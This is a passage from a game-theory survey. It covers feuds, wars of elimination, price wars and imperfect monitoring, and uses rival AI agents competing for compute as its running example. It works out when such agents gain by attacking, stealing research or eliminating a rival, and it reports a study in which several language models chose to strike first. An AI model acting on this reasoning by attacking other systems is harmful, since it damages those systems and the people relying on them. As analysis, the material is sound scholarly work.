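More destructive weapons make equilibria with even lower payoffs possible. If an attack takes c points from the attacker and h from its victim, then by the same calculation as before, the feud with alternating war and truce is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least c/h. In the running example, c is 1 and h is 3, so the threshold is 1/3. If an attack did 10 points of damage instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.1 and the average payoff of patient agents in the feud would fall to −4.5. The best that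 both agents could get would still be 3 each.

For patient agents, the ability to attack mostly adds bad equilibria, since they could cooperate without that ability at any δ of 1/2 or more. The main exception is when the temptation to defect is unusually large. If an agent could steal research worth 200, and the only threat is permanent mutual defection, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.990. If the other agent threatens to attack forever instead, the thief would lose 5 per round rather than 2, and the threshold drops to 0.976.

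### Fighting between states that know everything

Political scientists have usually explained war between rational states by what the states don't know about each other. This doesn't explain long wars well, because after a few years of fighting each side normally has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites a count by Fearon in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Powell argues instead that rapid shifts in power make it impossible for the parties to commit to a settlement.

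Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, found that long wars are possible even when power doesn't shift and no information is missing. In his model, two states bargain over how to divide a flow of benefits. They take turns making offers, and after each rejected offer they choose whether to fight for that period. He made the assumptions as favourable to peace as he could. Both states know everything, fighting only harms them, both prefer peace to any kind of fighting, and peace is itself an equilibrium.

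He first shows that either state can be made to accept a bad settlement without any fighting. Suppose state 2 attacks state 1 for a period whenever state 1 rejects an offer, but there is peace when state 2 rejects one. Delay then hurts only state 1, so it accepts a small share immediately. A mirror-image equilibrium gives state 2 a small share.

The second step uses these bad settlements as threats. Both states make offers they know the other will reject, and fight until a fixed period, when they agree on a division. If either state tries to make peace earlier, they switch at once to the settlement that is worst for that state. Each keeps fighting to avoid that settlement.

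For example, suppose the benefits are 10 per period and the states split them equally in peacetime. Each gets 0 in a period when both fight, and a state under attack can get at most 1 by not fighting back. If both have a δ of 0.99, the worst settlement that a state making an offer can be forced to accept gives it about 3.01 per period. The states could then fight for 50 periods before agreeing on 5 each, the division they started with. Measured from the start, the war reduces each state's average payoff from 5 to about 3.03, which is slightly more than the 3.01 it would get by suing for peace in the first period.

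Slantchev illustrates the mechanism with the Vietnam War, in which each side believed that ending hostilities early would give the other an advantage in negotiations, and neither seriously tried to start talks under President Johnson. He also discusses Japan in 1945, when military leaders no longer expected to win but hoped to inflict enough casualties on an invading force to get better terms. Japan surrendered with more than two million men still under arms, after the Soviet Union entered the war and quickly defeated a supposedly elite Japanese army. In Slantchev's account, that defeat convinced the leaders that they couldn't hurt the United States enough to get better terms.

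He rightly presents these cases as plausibility checks rather than tests. The Japanese case fits his model only in part, because the leaders changed course when they discovered that they had overestimated their strength, and his model does not include that kind of learning.

The mechanism depends separately on how much a state suffers when attacked and how much it loses by attacking, as does the feud's threshold of c/h. Slantchev concludes that wars often end when one side loses the ability to hurt the other, even if it is far from destroyed. An agent that cannot be eliminated might still lose that ability, for example if its rival closes the security holes it was using. As long as both agents keep it, their feud cannot end this way.

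In Slantchev's model, an agreement ends the bargaining for good, so the standard folk theorems don't apply, as he notes. The two agents can't make a final agreement like this, because there is no court above them and either can attack again in the next round. His result is therefore best read as independent support for the idea that fully informed parties may fight because each fears what will happen if it stops first.

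Houba and Wen (2006), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, found that Slantchev had misidentified the worst equilibrium for the less patient player when the two players' discount factors differ. He had overlooked the gains that such players can make by trading payoffs over time. Their counterexample gives the less patient player even less than Slantchev's equilibrium did. His main conclusion still holds, and the correction, if anything, strengthens the threat behind the fighting. Houba and Wen also confirm that sufficiently patient players always have several equilibria in this kind of model.

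### The Hell game

A thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2023 takes the same logic to an extreme. A hundred players are locked in cages, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. Every round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and each player wants it as low as possible. Any player who turns their dial down makes that round cooler for everyone. Yet there is an equilibrium in which they all set their dials to 99 forever.

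The follow-up post *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* describes the rule that keeps them there. Everyone sets 99 as long as everyone followed the rule in the previous round. If anyone did not, everyone sets 100 for the next round. A player that turns its dial down to 30 cools the cages from 99 to 98.31 degrees for one round, but the temperature rises to 100 in the next, so the player gets 0.69 degrees of relief and then suffers 1 extra degree.

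Many readers found the example baffling, so another follow-up, *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, retells it with a punishment of 100 degrees for the rest of eternity. A commenter called folk theorems neutral because they show that equilibria exist at both 31 and 99 degrees, but not which will occur. The main objections to the example appear in the same discussion.

One commenter argued that the threat isn't credible because players have no reason to join in the punishment. When everyone else sets their dials to 100, a player can still lower the temperature from 100 to 99.3 by setting its own dial to 30.

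This objection is correct for a punishment that lasts forever. The others are meant to choose 100 forever whatever a player does, so each player would rather turn its own dial down, and the threat isn't credible. But the one-round punishment ends only if everyone carries it out. A player that refuses lowers the temperature in the current round from 100 to 99.3 degrees, but causes a second punishment round at 100 degrees instead of 99. If δ is at least 0.7, the discounted loss of 1 degree is at least as large as the immediate gain of 0.7, so the players would carry out the punishment and the equilibrium at 99 degrees is subgame perfect.

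The folk theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it can fail when three or more players always receive identical payoffs. In Ray's three-player example, the minmax payoff is 0, but no equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, because no combination of actions holds all three to their minmax payoffs at once. In the Hell game, by contrast, setting the hundred dials to 100 punishes everyone at once.

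### Slips, stubborn players and small groups

The objection that the Hell game is fragile is stronger. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* considers one player that sets its dial to 30 and leaves it there. The others are then supposed to choose 100 in every round, so turning down their own dials can't bring any further punishment. They all turn their dials down, and the temperature falls to 30.

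Occasional mistakes are just as damaging. Suppose each player slips in 1% of rounds and sets its dial too low. The probability that none of a player's 99 opponents slips in a given round is 0.99^99, or 0.37. In the other 63% of rounds, punishment will follow whatever that player does. Turning its dial down still saves it about 0.7 degrees at once, but now raises the next round's temperature by only about 0.37 degrees on average. No δ is high enough to make that a deterrent, so the equilibrium fails. Even if players hardly discount at all, the equilibrium holds only if each slips in no more than about 0.36% of rounds, or one in 280.

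*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* proposes a sturdier version. The players start at 99 − m degrees, and the target rises by one degree for each player that disobeyed in the previous round. This leaves room to punish further offences until more than m players have stopped obeying. With m = 10, the cages would be at 89 degrees, and the design could withstand about ten permanent rebels. It fails at around 30 rebels, because a one-degree rise on the remaining 70 dials then heats the cages by only 0.7 degrees, which is about as much as a player can cool them by turning down its own dial.

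Another weakness is that small groups can gain by deviating together, since a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone. One commenter pointed out that players who could communicate a little would soon form a coalition. Two players are enough in the original Hell game, because if both set their dials to 30 permanently, the temperature could not exceed 98.6, below the 99 they had before.

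Another comment reports a small simulation in which agents chose among four strategies: always 30, always 100, the Hell rule, and random numbers. They occasionally switched, favouring strategies that had earned more. All ten runs ended with everyone at 30, so populations that started with randomly chosen strategies didn't drift into the bad equilibrium. Another commenter noted that the simulation doesn't show how quickly a population already in that equilibrium would escape.

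The two-agent feud is much less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose both agents read the same log, which records an attack as restraint 1% of the time but never records restraint as an attack. When both attack, the log shows both attacks with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and otherwise the war round repeats. In the condition for continuing to attack, 0.98δ replaces δ, so the threshold for δ rises only from 0.333 to 0.340. If the log also records restraint as an attack 1% of the time, the threshold is 0.345.

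The errors also make the feud slightly more violent, because the agents lose a truce each time one occurs. Very patient agents would average −1.02 instead of −1. They could sustain the feud even if the log missed 42% of attacks, more than a hundred times the error rate that ruins the Hell game. An agent's own restraint nearly always determines whether the truce arrives on time when it has only one rival, but seldom does when there are 99 others who each make mistakes.

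With only two agents, no small group can break away from the rest, either. The only possible coalition is both of them, so they would have to agree to end the feud.

The argument about the stubborn player carries over. If one agent stops attacking and convinces its rival that it will never attack again, the rival has no truce to wait for. Its best reply is to stop as well, since attacking an agent that defects earns it 0 and defecting earns it 1. Both then get 1 per round. Until the rival is convinced, the stubborn agent gets −2 per round, about 1 less than it would have earned in the feud. Afterwards it gains about 2 per round. If the rival needed ten rounds of restraint to be convinced, an agent with a δ of 0.99 would gain much more than it lost. But the rival has to see the restraint as a permanent change. If it treats each round without an attack as a lapse, as it would under the feud's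 rules, it will keep attacking.

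## What changes when a rival can be eliminated

Each agent in the feud attacks because it expects to lose more by stopping first, not because it is trying to win. An agent that could eliminate its rival permanently would have another reason to fight, and that reason would be stronger for a more patient agent.

Suppose the pool of computing power is worth 8 per round. In peace, each agent takes half and spends 1 on protecting itself from the other, which leaves the usual 3. A war costs each agent 20 in total, and each has an even chance of winning. The winner then has the whole pool forever and nobody to guard against, so it earns 8 per round, while the loser earns nothing. If the length of the war itself is ignored, war is better than peace when

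−20 + ½ × 8/(1 − δ) > 3/(1 − δ).

War is worth more than peace when 1/(1 − δ) > 20, or when δ is above 0.95. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 30 and war 20. At δ = 0.98, peace is worth 150 and war 180. A δ of 0.98 roughly corresponds to monthly rounds with a 20% yearly risk that the game ends.

If neither agent can win a war, each loses 20 by fighting and they share the pool afterwards as they did before, so peace is better at every δ.

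The motive also depends on the size of the prize. If the winner earned only 6 per round, the two agents' combined earnings in peace, an even chance of winning would be worth 3 per round, and the 20 would be a pure loss. War then makes sense only if the winner saves something that both sides were spending in peace, or if an agent can choose a moment when it is more likely to win than lose. Economists have modelled both cases.

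### Fighting to save the cost of defence

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, modelled two agents that compete for a prize in every period. Both must pay for arms, because nobody can enforce an agreement to disarm. They can settle, with one paying the other if necessary, or they can fight. A fight destroys part of that period's prize, and the loser drops out for good. The agents fight if

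δ > D/(D + E),

where D is the value that the fight destroys and E is what the two agents together spend on arms each period. Above this threshold no payment can buy peace, because the cost of staying armed leaves the two agents with less in total than they would expect from a war. The threat of later retaliation doesn't help either, since a defeated agent is no longer there to retaliate.

McBride and Skaperdas trace the idea to earlier models with a fixed number of periods by Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas, among others. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) had already found that conflict can waste more resources when agents value the future more highly. In their model, waste also increases with the agents' initial resources, how fast those resources can grow, and the effectiveness of fighting.

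*The Costs of Conflict*, a reply to this line of work, objects that such models usually assume that the destruction from a war doesn't depend on how heavily the two sides have armed. If better-armed agents do more damage, cooperation becomes more likely. This is because doubling arms spending in the formula above doubles what a victory would save, but if it also doubles the damage, the threshold doesn't change.

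McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pairs of participants competed for 100 points per round, and each spent 30 on "arms". If both chose to split the prize, each earned 20 per round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 and then earned nothing. A fight destroyed 30 points, so the threshold for δ was 30/(30 + 60), or 1/3.

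| Chance of another round | Expected points each if both split | Expected points each from a fight | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

The participants fought much more often when the game had a future. They responded less to the size of the gain from fighting, which was five times as large at 0.75 as at 0.5 but hardly changed their choices. Each pair chose only once, and a settlement in the first round automatically applied to all later ones. The experiment therefore shows that people take a gamble more often when its prize lasts longer, but not how they would behave if they could threaten each other or retaliate.

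*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a different motive, the fear of a rival that is growing stronger. One participant proposed how to divide a resource. The other, the responder, could accept the offer or fight, which meant starting a costly lottery whose winner kept everything from then on. The proposer's chance of winning that lottery rose from 30% in the first round to 70% afterwards. If the chance of another round is 70%, the responder should therefore fight in the first round, while still the stronger side. If the chance of another round is 30%, the responder should accept a good enough offer.

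Once participants had some experience, they rejected 63% of first offers in the long game and 51% in the short one. The evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.08), although the gap was larger and clearer among the more generous offers. The theory predicts no rejections in the short game, so it predicted the direction of the change better than how often people would fight.

### Why patient firms fight until one remains

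In the calculation at the start of this section, war and peace could both be equilibria at some levels of patience. But Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, proved that under certain conditions, sufficiently patient firms start a price war almost immediately in every Nash equilibrium and fight until at most one of them is left. He calls this result an anti-folk theorem.

His firms compete in every period, as in a standard repeated game, but each also has a level of financial strength that everyone can see. It moves up and down at random, partly in response to profits. A firm that earns too little for too long may go bankrupt, and a bankrupt firm never returns. Wiseman makes three assumptions about this process:

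- Any firm can hold its rivals' profits low enough to bankrupt them eventually, without making its own bankruptcy certain.
- Firms that share the highest possible joint profit do not go bankrupt.
- As long as a firm survives, its strength keeps moving through the whole range, so every firm eventually has a turn at being strong while its rivals are weak.

The theorem also requires monopoly profit to be large enough. For a firm at its strongest facing rivals at their weakest, that profit multiplied by the firm's chance of winning a price war must exceed an equal share of what the firms could earn by colluding.

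Suppose two firms can together earn 6 per period, a monopolist would also earn 6, and a firm at its strongest wins a price war with probability 0.7. A very patient firm hardly cares about losses during the war, so it can secure an average of nearly 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 per period by waiting until it is strongest and then attacking. Its rival can do the same. But the two firms cannot average 4.2 each in a market that yields only 6, so one of them must be eliminated before both have had the chance to attack at their strongest.

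The firm that is weaker today would promise its rival 4.2 per period forever to avoid a war, but once it became stronger, it would do better by fighting than by keeping the promise. The firm that is stronger today can foresee this, so it attacks while it has the advantage. The agents in the feud could escape by changing what they expected of each other, but these firms cannot, because no equilibrium keeps both in the market for long.

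Wiseman's historical examples include a price war between steamboat companies on the route from New Jersey to Manhattan in 1824–1826. At one point Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line charged no fare and gave passengers a free dinner. Its poorer competitor eventually collapsed.

Wiseman also gives the example of the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, whose members could not eliminate each other because bankruptcy did not remove a railroad from the market. The courts relieved bankrupt lines of most of their fixed costs and instructed them to cut prices to win business. Wiseman points out that the usual collusive equilibria return if firms cannot drive each other out.

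The condition on the prize can also fail when elimination is possible. In another of his examples, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street and customers dislike walking. A shop left alone would still serve only its own half of the street, so the two shops together earn twice what a monopolist would. Even certain victory would therefore not justify a war. Two AI agents would be in a similar position if each did work that the other needed and could not do itself.

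The theorem describes the limit as δ approaches 1. Away from that limit, greater patience can make collusion easier or harder, because it lowers the relative value of a quick gain from cheating but also makes the losses in a price war matter less. In some of Wiseman's examples, firms collude while they are equally strong and fight when one gets ahead. In another, the firms can't avoid a price war by splitting the profit equally, but they can by giving 90% of it to whichever is currently stronger.

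### When the winner would face someone else

Wiseman found that a supply of new competitors can restore collusion. A lone survivor attracts challengers, because a newcomer has a reasonable chance of beating one firm but a much smaller chance of beating several that fight it together. In his model of price competition, a large enough group of patient firms can keep prices at the monopoly level and jointly threaten any newcomer with a price war, because each firm gains more from keeping the others as allies than from driving them out.

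Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, reaches a related conclusion about agents that want to survive but do not know who else is nearby. He analyses the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should attack as soon as it detects another. Third parties might punish an attacker or help an agent that showed restraint. Dam shows that an argument for striking first that assumes nothing about these third parties fails if there is an even chance that one of them acts, unless every other choice is known to be fatal. In one example, an agent faces a rival that is certain to keep attacking. Over two further rounds, striking first is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that a third party acts is at most about 45%. Over two hundred rounds, the limit falls to about 4%.

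Dam's result means that, above those limits, whether striking first is a mistake depends on how third parties would respond. An agent that has never observed them has little basis for predicting what they would do.

### Punishments that expose the punisher

Elimination can also undermine the punishments that support cooperation. *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints* (Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, 2015) studies two firms that cannot save profits, so a loss in any period removes a firm from the market. The paper calls a pair of outputs *bankruptcy-free* if neither firm makes a loss and neither can bankrupt the other without bankrupting itself.

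Grim trigger relies on a permanent return to ordinary competition, but in this model that competition may bankrupt a firm. A firm with lower costs may be able to flood the market until the price falls below its rival's costs but stays above its own. A patient firm would do this, because a short period of lower profits would give it a permanent monopoly. The punishment would then end with the rival's bankruptcy instead of lasting forever.

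The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose an agent that defects leaves its own systems unguarded, so that a single attack can remove it, while a cooperating agent is safe. Once grim trigger is set off, both agents defect and get 1 per round. An agent that attacks instead gets 0 in that round and 8 in every later one, which is better at any δ above 1/8. Grim trigger deters defection only if δ is at least 1/2, so whenever the agents are patient enough for the threat to work, an agent would do better by attacking than by defecting forever as the threat requires.

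Firms can still sustain collusion with other punishments. Beviá and colleagues prove a modified folk theorem for firms whose average costs rise with output. Patient firms can sustain any bankruptcy-free outputs that give each firm more than its minmax payoff, calculated using only bankruptcy-free outputs. This minimum is higher than the standard one because a firm can't punish its rival in ways that would expose itself to bankruptcy. Agents that cannot be eliminated don't face this restriction, so they can hold each other to lower payoffs.

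The same economists summarize their later work in *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, where they add that the result for two firms does not hold for three. If the last two firms would compete ruthlessly with each other, none of the three gains by eliminating a competitor.

### Language models in a game that one attack ends

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how language models behave when a single attack by either side ends the game. In each round, two agents simultaneously chose to attack or do nothing. The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving numerical payoffs. Attacking a passive agent was best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. The games lasted at most ten rounds, but the agents were told only that the number of rounds was unknown.

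Three other treatments each changed one feature. They added a third agent, let the agents send public messages, or announced that there would be exactly ten rounds. Four models played 20 games each per treatment, for 80 games per treatment. The share of games that ended in an attack was:

| | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents with messages | Two agents, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
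| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| **Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| **All four** | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% | 100% |

The models differed so much that the averages are a poor guide to any one of them. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, while GPT-5 nearly always did. GPT-5 wrote in its private reasoning that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet more often wrote about the value of a long run of peaceful rounds.

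Some of the increase with three agents comes from having one more agent that might attack. But individual agents were also more likely to attack. Across all games, about 49% of agents attacked in the two-agent version and 62% in the three-agent version.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret, because most of the reduction in wars happened before anyone had read one. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round, but 33 of the 34 wars in the game with messages began in the first round, as did 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game. Knowing they could communicate later apparently made the agents more willing to wait.

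The main limitation for this question is that an attack ended the game for both sides in every treatment. The attacker did not go on to benefit from its rival's absence, as the winner does in Wiseman's model, and the victim could not retaliate, as a surviving agent could.

Mutual restraint and immediate attack can both be equilibria in this game too. With the running example's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no payoffs after the game ends, restraint is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.4, while attacking immediately is one at every δ. Since the models knew neither the size of the payoffs nor the chance of another round, neither choice was clearly a mistake. The results suggest that some models strike first when they cannot be punished for it, but they are not evidence that the same models would attack a rival that would survive.

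### The lost prize and the lost threat

An agent that cannot eliminate its rival cannot win permanently, but it also cannot threaten its rival with destruction. That threat gives the rival a strong reason to behave well, so one might expect cooperation to be harder without it.

How severely elimination punishes an agent depends on what the agent cares about. If it gets 0 per round after its removal, that is better than the −2 it would get if its rival attacked it forever. Elimination is the harsher threat only if the agent considers its absence worse than being attacked forever, perhaps because its rival would undo its work once it was gone.

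Suppose such an agent values its absence at −10 per round and could steal research worth 200. Certain removal in the next round would deter it if δ were at least about 0.94, while the threat of endless attack would deter it only if δ were at least about 0.976. Much milder threats are enough when the temptation is small.

Elimination is also a poor threat when the agent making it would profit from carrying it out, because a rival that expects to be attacked whether or not it cooperates gains nothing by cooperating. The threat works best when elimination would hurt both sides, as it would for the two shops, but then neither has much reason to eliminate the other.

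For patient agents, then, losing the prize for eliminating a rival usually matters more than losing the threat of elimination. The prize creates a motive for war that can make lasting peace impossible, whereas the threat matters mainly when the temptation to cheat is very large. But invulnerability only restores the range of outcomes in the ordinary folk theorem, including the feuds. In the running example, two agents that cannot eliminate each other can be stuck at −1 or worse per round indefinitely, whereas a war of elimination ends and the loser then gets 0 per round.

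Agents can still have a reason to fight when neither can be eliminated. A rival with offline backups might survive a war but permanently lose most of its hardware and its ability to attack. If the winner then earned 6 per round and the loser 1, each agent could expect an average of 3.5 per round after the war, compared with 3 in peace. With the same cost of 20, war would be worthwhile at any δ above 0.975. This motive disappears completely only if the loser can recover its position.

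### Rivals that are almost impossible to remove

Suppose that each round of mutual attack has a small probability e of removing one of the two agents, and that either is equally likely to be the one removed. A round of war costs each agent 6, because it gets −3 instead of 3. In return, it brings a chance e of ending the contest, after which each agent can expect 4 per round on average instead of 3. Fighting until one agent is gone is better than permanent peace if

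e × δ/(1 − δ) > 6.

For any e above zero, some δ below 1 satisfies this condition. δ must exceed 0.984 if each round of war has a 10% chance of removing an agent, and 0.9983 if the chance is 1%. Sharing the pool differently cannot prevent the war, because each agent could secure more than 3 per round by fighting, and together they have only 6 to share.

If the agents discount the future only because the game might end for other reasons, the condition means that the chance of a round of war removing an agent must be about six times the chance that the game ends that round anyway. A smaller chance of victory can therefore tempt the agents to fight when the game is less likely to end for other reasons. With monthly rounds and a 20% yearly risk of the game ending, a year of war would need roughly a 76% chance of removing one of the agents. With a 5% yearly risk, it would need 27%, and with a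 1% risk, only 6%.

The agents act on their estimates of e, which may be wrong. A rival with secret backups may be impossible to eliminate, but the backups won't deter an attacker that thinks it can eliminate the rival. The rival would be safer if it could prove that the backups exist without revealing where they are.

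## How observation errors start feuds and limit cooperation

Suppose two grim-trigger players share a log of their actions, and each time an agent cooperates there is a 1% chance that the log shows a defection instead. In a round where both cooperate, the log is clean with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Otherwise they defect forever, for 1 per round. An agent's average payoff V therefore satisfies

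V = 3(1 − δ) + δ(0.9801V + 0.0199 × 1).

This gives 2.70 at δ = 0.9, 1.67 at δ = 0.99 and 1.10 at δ = 0.999. More patient agents do worse under this strategy because they give more weight to the rounds after the first false report, which arrives after about 50 rounds on average. An agent with a δ of 0.9 gives those rounds almost no weight, whereas an agent with a δ of 0.999 cares mostly about them.

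Grim trigger remains an equilibrium at any discount factor δ above about 0.51, compared with 0.50 when the log is perfect, so neither agent gains by leaving this path. Both agents may be sure that the report was false, since neither had any reason to defect, but they still defect because each expects the other to.

Tit-for-tat does better at first. Suppose the log also records 1% of defections as cooperation. After one false report, the agents take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. The next error moves them either back to mutual cooperation or on to mutual defection. Over time they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four combinations, so each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Rarer errors only delay this decline, so even at one error in a million rounds, sufficiently patient agents would still average 2.25. If the only errors were cooperation recorded as defection, the long-run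 average would fall to 1, because nothing would lead the agents out of mutual defection.

When players retaliate with attacks, the same process is more like a feud. If the log records one cooperative move as an attack, two tit-for-tat players take turns attacking each other, and each alternates between earning 4 and −3, or 0.5 on average. If the log sometimes records cooperation as an attack and sometimes an attack as cooperation, each player averages 0.25 in the long run.

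### Four ways to forgive

*Generous tit-for-tat* ignores some recorded defections at random. If each agent forgives 30% of them, and the log misrecords 1% of cooperative moves and 1% of defections, very patient agents average 2.98 per round. But forgiveness weakens the deterrent, so δ must now be at least 0.97. A rival that always defects also earns about 2.2 per round against a generous player, compared with about 1.04 against ordinary tit-for-tat. The injured agent would still do better by not retaliating. When δ is at least 0.97, the best reply to a generous player is to always cooperate, so each agent has a reason to drop the retaliation that deters the other from defecting.

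*Contrite tit-for-tat* tracks which agent is at fault. If an agent defects without cause according to the log, it accepts one round of retaliation, cooperating while the other defects, and then both cooperate again. Each error lowers the pair's total payoff by one point, because the retaliation round yields 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3. The average payoff is 2.99. The punisher gets 5 instead of 3, and the agent at fault prefers accepting the punishment to prolonging it. The strategy depends heavily on the shared log. If only one agent sees the false report, the other thinks the retaliation is unprovoked and retaliates in turn.

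Another fix is to limit the length of the punishment. In the running example, one round of mutual defection is not quite enough to deter cheating, because the cheater gains 2 points now and loses only 2 a round later. Two rounds are enough at any δ above about 0.64. Each agent then loses about 4 points per false report and averages 2.92 points a round or a little more.

The table compares these strategies when the log errs 1% of the time in both directions.

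| Response to a recorded defection | Lowest δ that deters defection | Average at δ = 0.9 | Average at δ = 0.99 | Average at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.51 | 2.70 | 1.67 | 1.10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.68 | 2.91 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 30% | 0.97 | – | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.68 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.64 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

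Harsher punishments reduce payoffs more when agents can make observation errors. Without errors, one round of mutual attack was the best deterrent for impatient agents, and it didn't reduce their payoffs because they never had to carry it out. With errors, they carry it out in about one round in fifty. Even if the log recorded attacks perfectly, very patient agents would have an average payoff of only about 2.88.

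A fourth option, leniency, is to retaliate only after two defections in a row. This filters out most isolated errors, but a rival that knows the rule can defect every other round. The rival would average 4 per round and leave the lenient player with 1.5.

### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this problem in a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms keep to the agreement while the price stays above a threshold. When the price drops below it, they compete for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

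No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, so the firms know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They fight anyway because, if price falls caused by weak demand went unpunished, a firm could cheat and blame the market. The row for two rounds of mutual defection in the table above shows a small price war of this kind.

The next question is how much of this fighting is unavoidable. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, gave an answer for partners who always receive the same treatment, so that any punishment hurts both. Suppose a bad signal appears with probability p when both cooperate and q when one defects. The punishment must take enough from a cheat to cancel its gain, but the agents also suffer it whenever a bad signal appears by chance. Working out the smallest sufficient punishment gives a ceiling on each agent's average payoff:

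cooperative payoff − (deviation gain)/(likelihood ratio − 1),

where the likelihood ratio is q/p.

Suppose the log shows only whether somebody defected, not who, and never misses a real defection. Then p = 0.0199 and q = 1, so the ratio is about 50.25 and the ceiling is 3 − 2/49.25 = 2.96.

The agents can reach this ceiling with a milder form of grim trigger. After a bad report, they draw a shared random number and begin permanent defection only with some probability. That probability must be 11.6% at δ = 0.9, 1.05% at δ = 0.99 and 0.10% at δ = 0.999. The average is 2.96 in all three cases. More patient agents need a smaller threat, so ordinary grim trigger did badly at high δ because it made permanent defection certain after a bad report.

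The ceiling doesn't depend on δ, so patience cannot raise it. If a defection only doubled the chance of a bad report, the ceiling would be 3 − 2/(2 − 1) = 1, the payoff from permanent mutual defection, and shared punishments could not sustain cooperation.

### Signals that show who did it

Shared punishments are wasteful because both agents lose whenever the log is wrong. If the log shows which agent apparently defected, they can instead shift payoffs from that agent to the other. An error then makes one agent worse off and the other better off, and over many rounds these transfers roughly cancel out. Contrite tit-for-tat works this way, except that it loses one point with each error.

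In 1994 Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin turned this idea into a folk theorem for public but unreliable signals. Roughly, a deviation by one player must change the frequencies of the signals differently from a deviation by another, so that the players can tell the two apart statistically even if any single signal is ambiguous. Sufficiently patient players can then get as close as they like to full efficiency, which in the running example means average payoffs approaching 3 despite a fixed error rate.

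A log with a separate entry for each agent passes this test, but a market price usually fails it. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which the price is high 90% of the time when two firms both cooperate, 80% when only one cheats, and 10% when both cheat. A low price is evidence of cheating, but it doesn't show which firm cheated. If the firms do not randomise, their combined average payoff cannot exceed 2, which is less than full cooperation would give them, however patient they are.

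Sometimes cheating at random raises the ceiling on each firm's payoff from 1 to about 1.04. When the other firm may be cheating too, a firm's own cheating can cut the chance of a high price from 80% to 10%, which makes it much easier to detect. But like randomised punishments, random cheating depends on later payoffs that fit the exact δ, and Cavounidis and colleagues show that firms can't use it if they don't know δ precisely.

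### How much information cooperation needs

The 1994 theorem fixes the quality of the signals and lets δ approach 1. It doesn't tell a pair of agents with a given δ whether their logs are good enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved an inequality that links the two. In any Nash equilibrium, for any player and any way of deviating,

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

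Under the inequality, a threat works only if deviating changes the signals, the signals change the deviator's later payoffs, and those payoffs change fairly soon, because agents discount the future. If either change is too small or the payoffs change too late, deviating pays.

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the signals. A deviation changes each signal's probability by some fraction of its value under the planned action, and detectability is the average of the squares of these fractions when the agent follows the plan. For a log that records each action correctly with probability π, detectability is (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)). The payoff variance is the variance of the agent's payoff per round over the whole course of play.

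In the running example, suppose the agents want to cooperate in 95% of rounds, with the other 5% divided equally between rounds in which only one agent defects and rounds in which only the other does. An agent that always defected instead would gain 2 in 95% of the rounds and 1 in another 2.5%, or 1.925 on average. The payoff variance is about 0.324. The deviation changes the agent's action in 97.5% of rounds, so the inequality requires

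δ/(1 − δ) × 0.975 × detectability × 0.324 ≥ 1.925².

| Share of actions the log records correctly | Detectability | Lowest δ the inequality allows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.1 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.986 |
| 51% | 0.0016 | 0.99986 |

At a δ of about 0.98, the value for monthly rounds in the earlier example, the agents could not cooperate this often with a log that is right 60% of the time. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. With a log that is right 99% of the time, a δ as low as 0.11 meets it, but cooperation requires a higher δ than that even when monitoring is perfect.

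Sugaya and Wolitzky's inequality holds whether the signals are public or private, even if a neutral mediator collects every signal and advises each agent separately. The mediator can therefore help agents use the information they have, but they still can't exceed the limit set by the inequality. If the mediator has to rely on the agents' own reports of what they saw, the limit is tighter, because an agent that deviates can also falsify its report.

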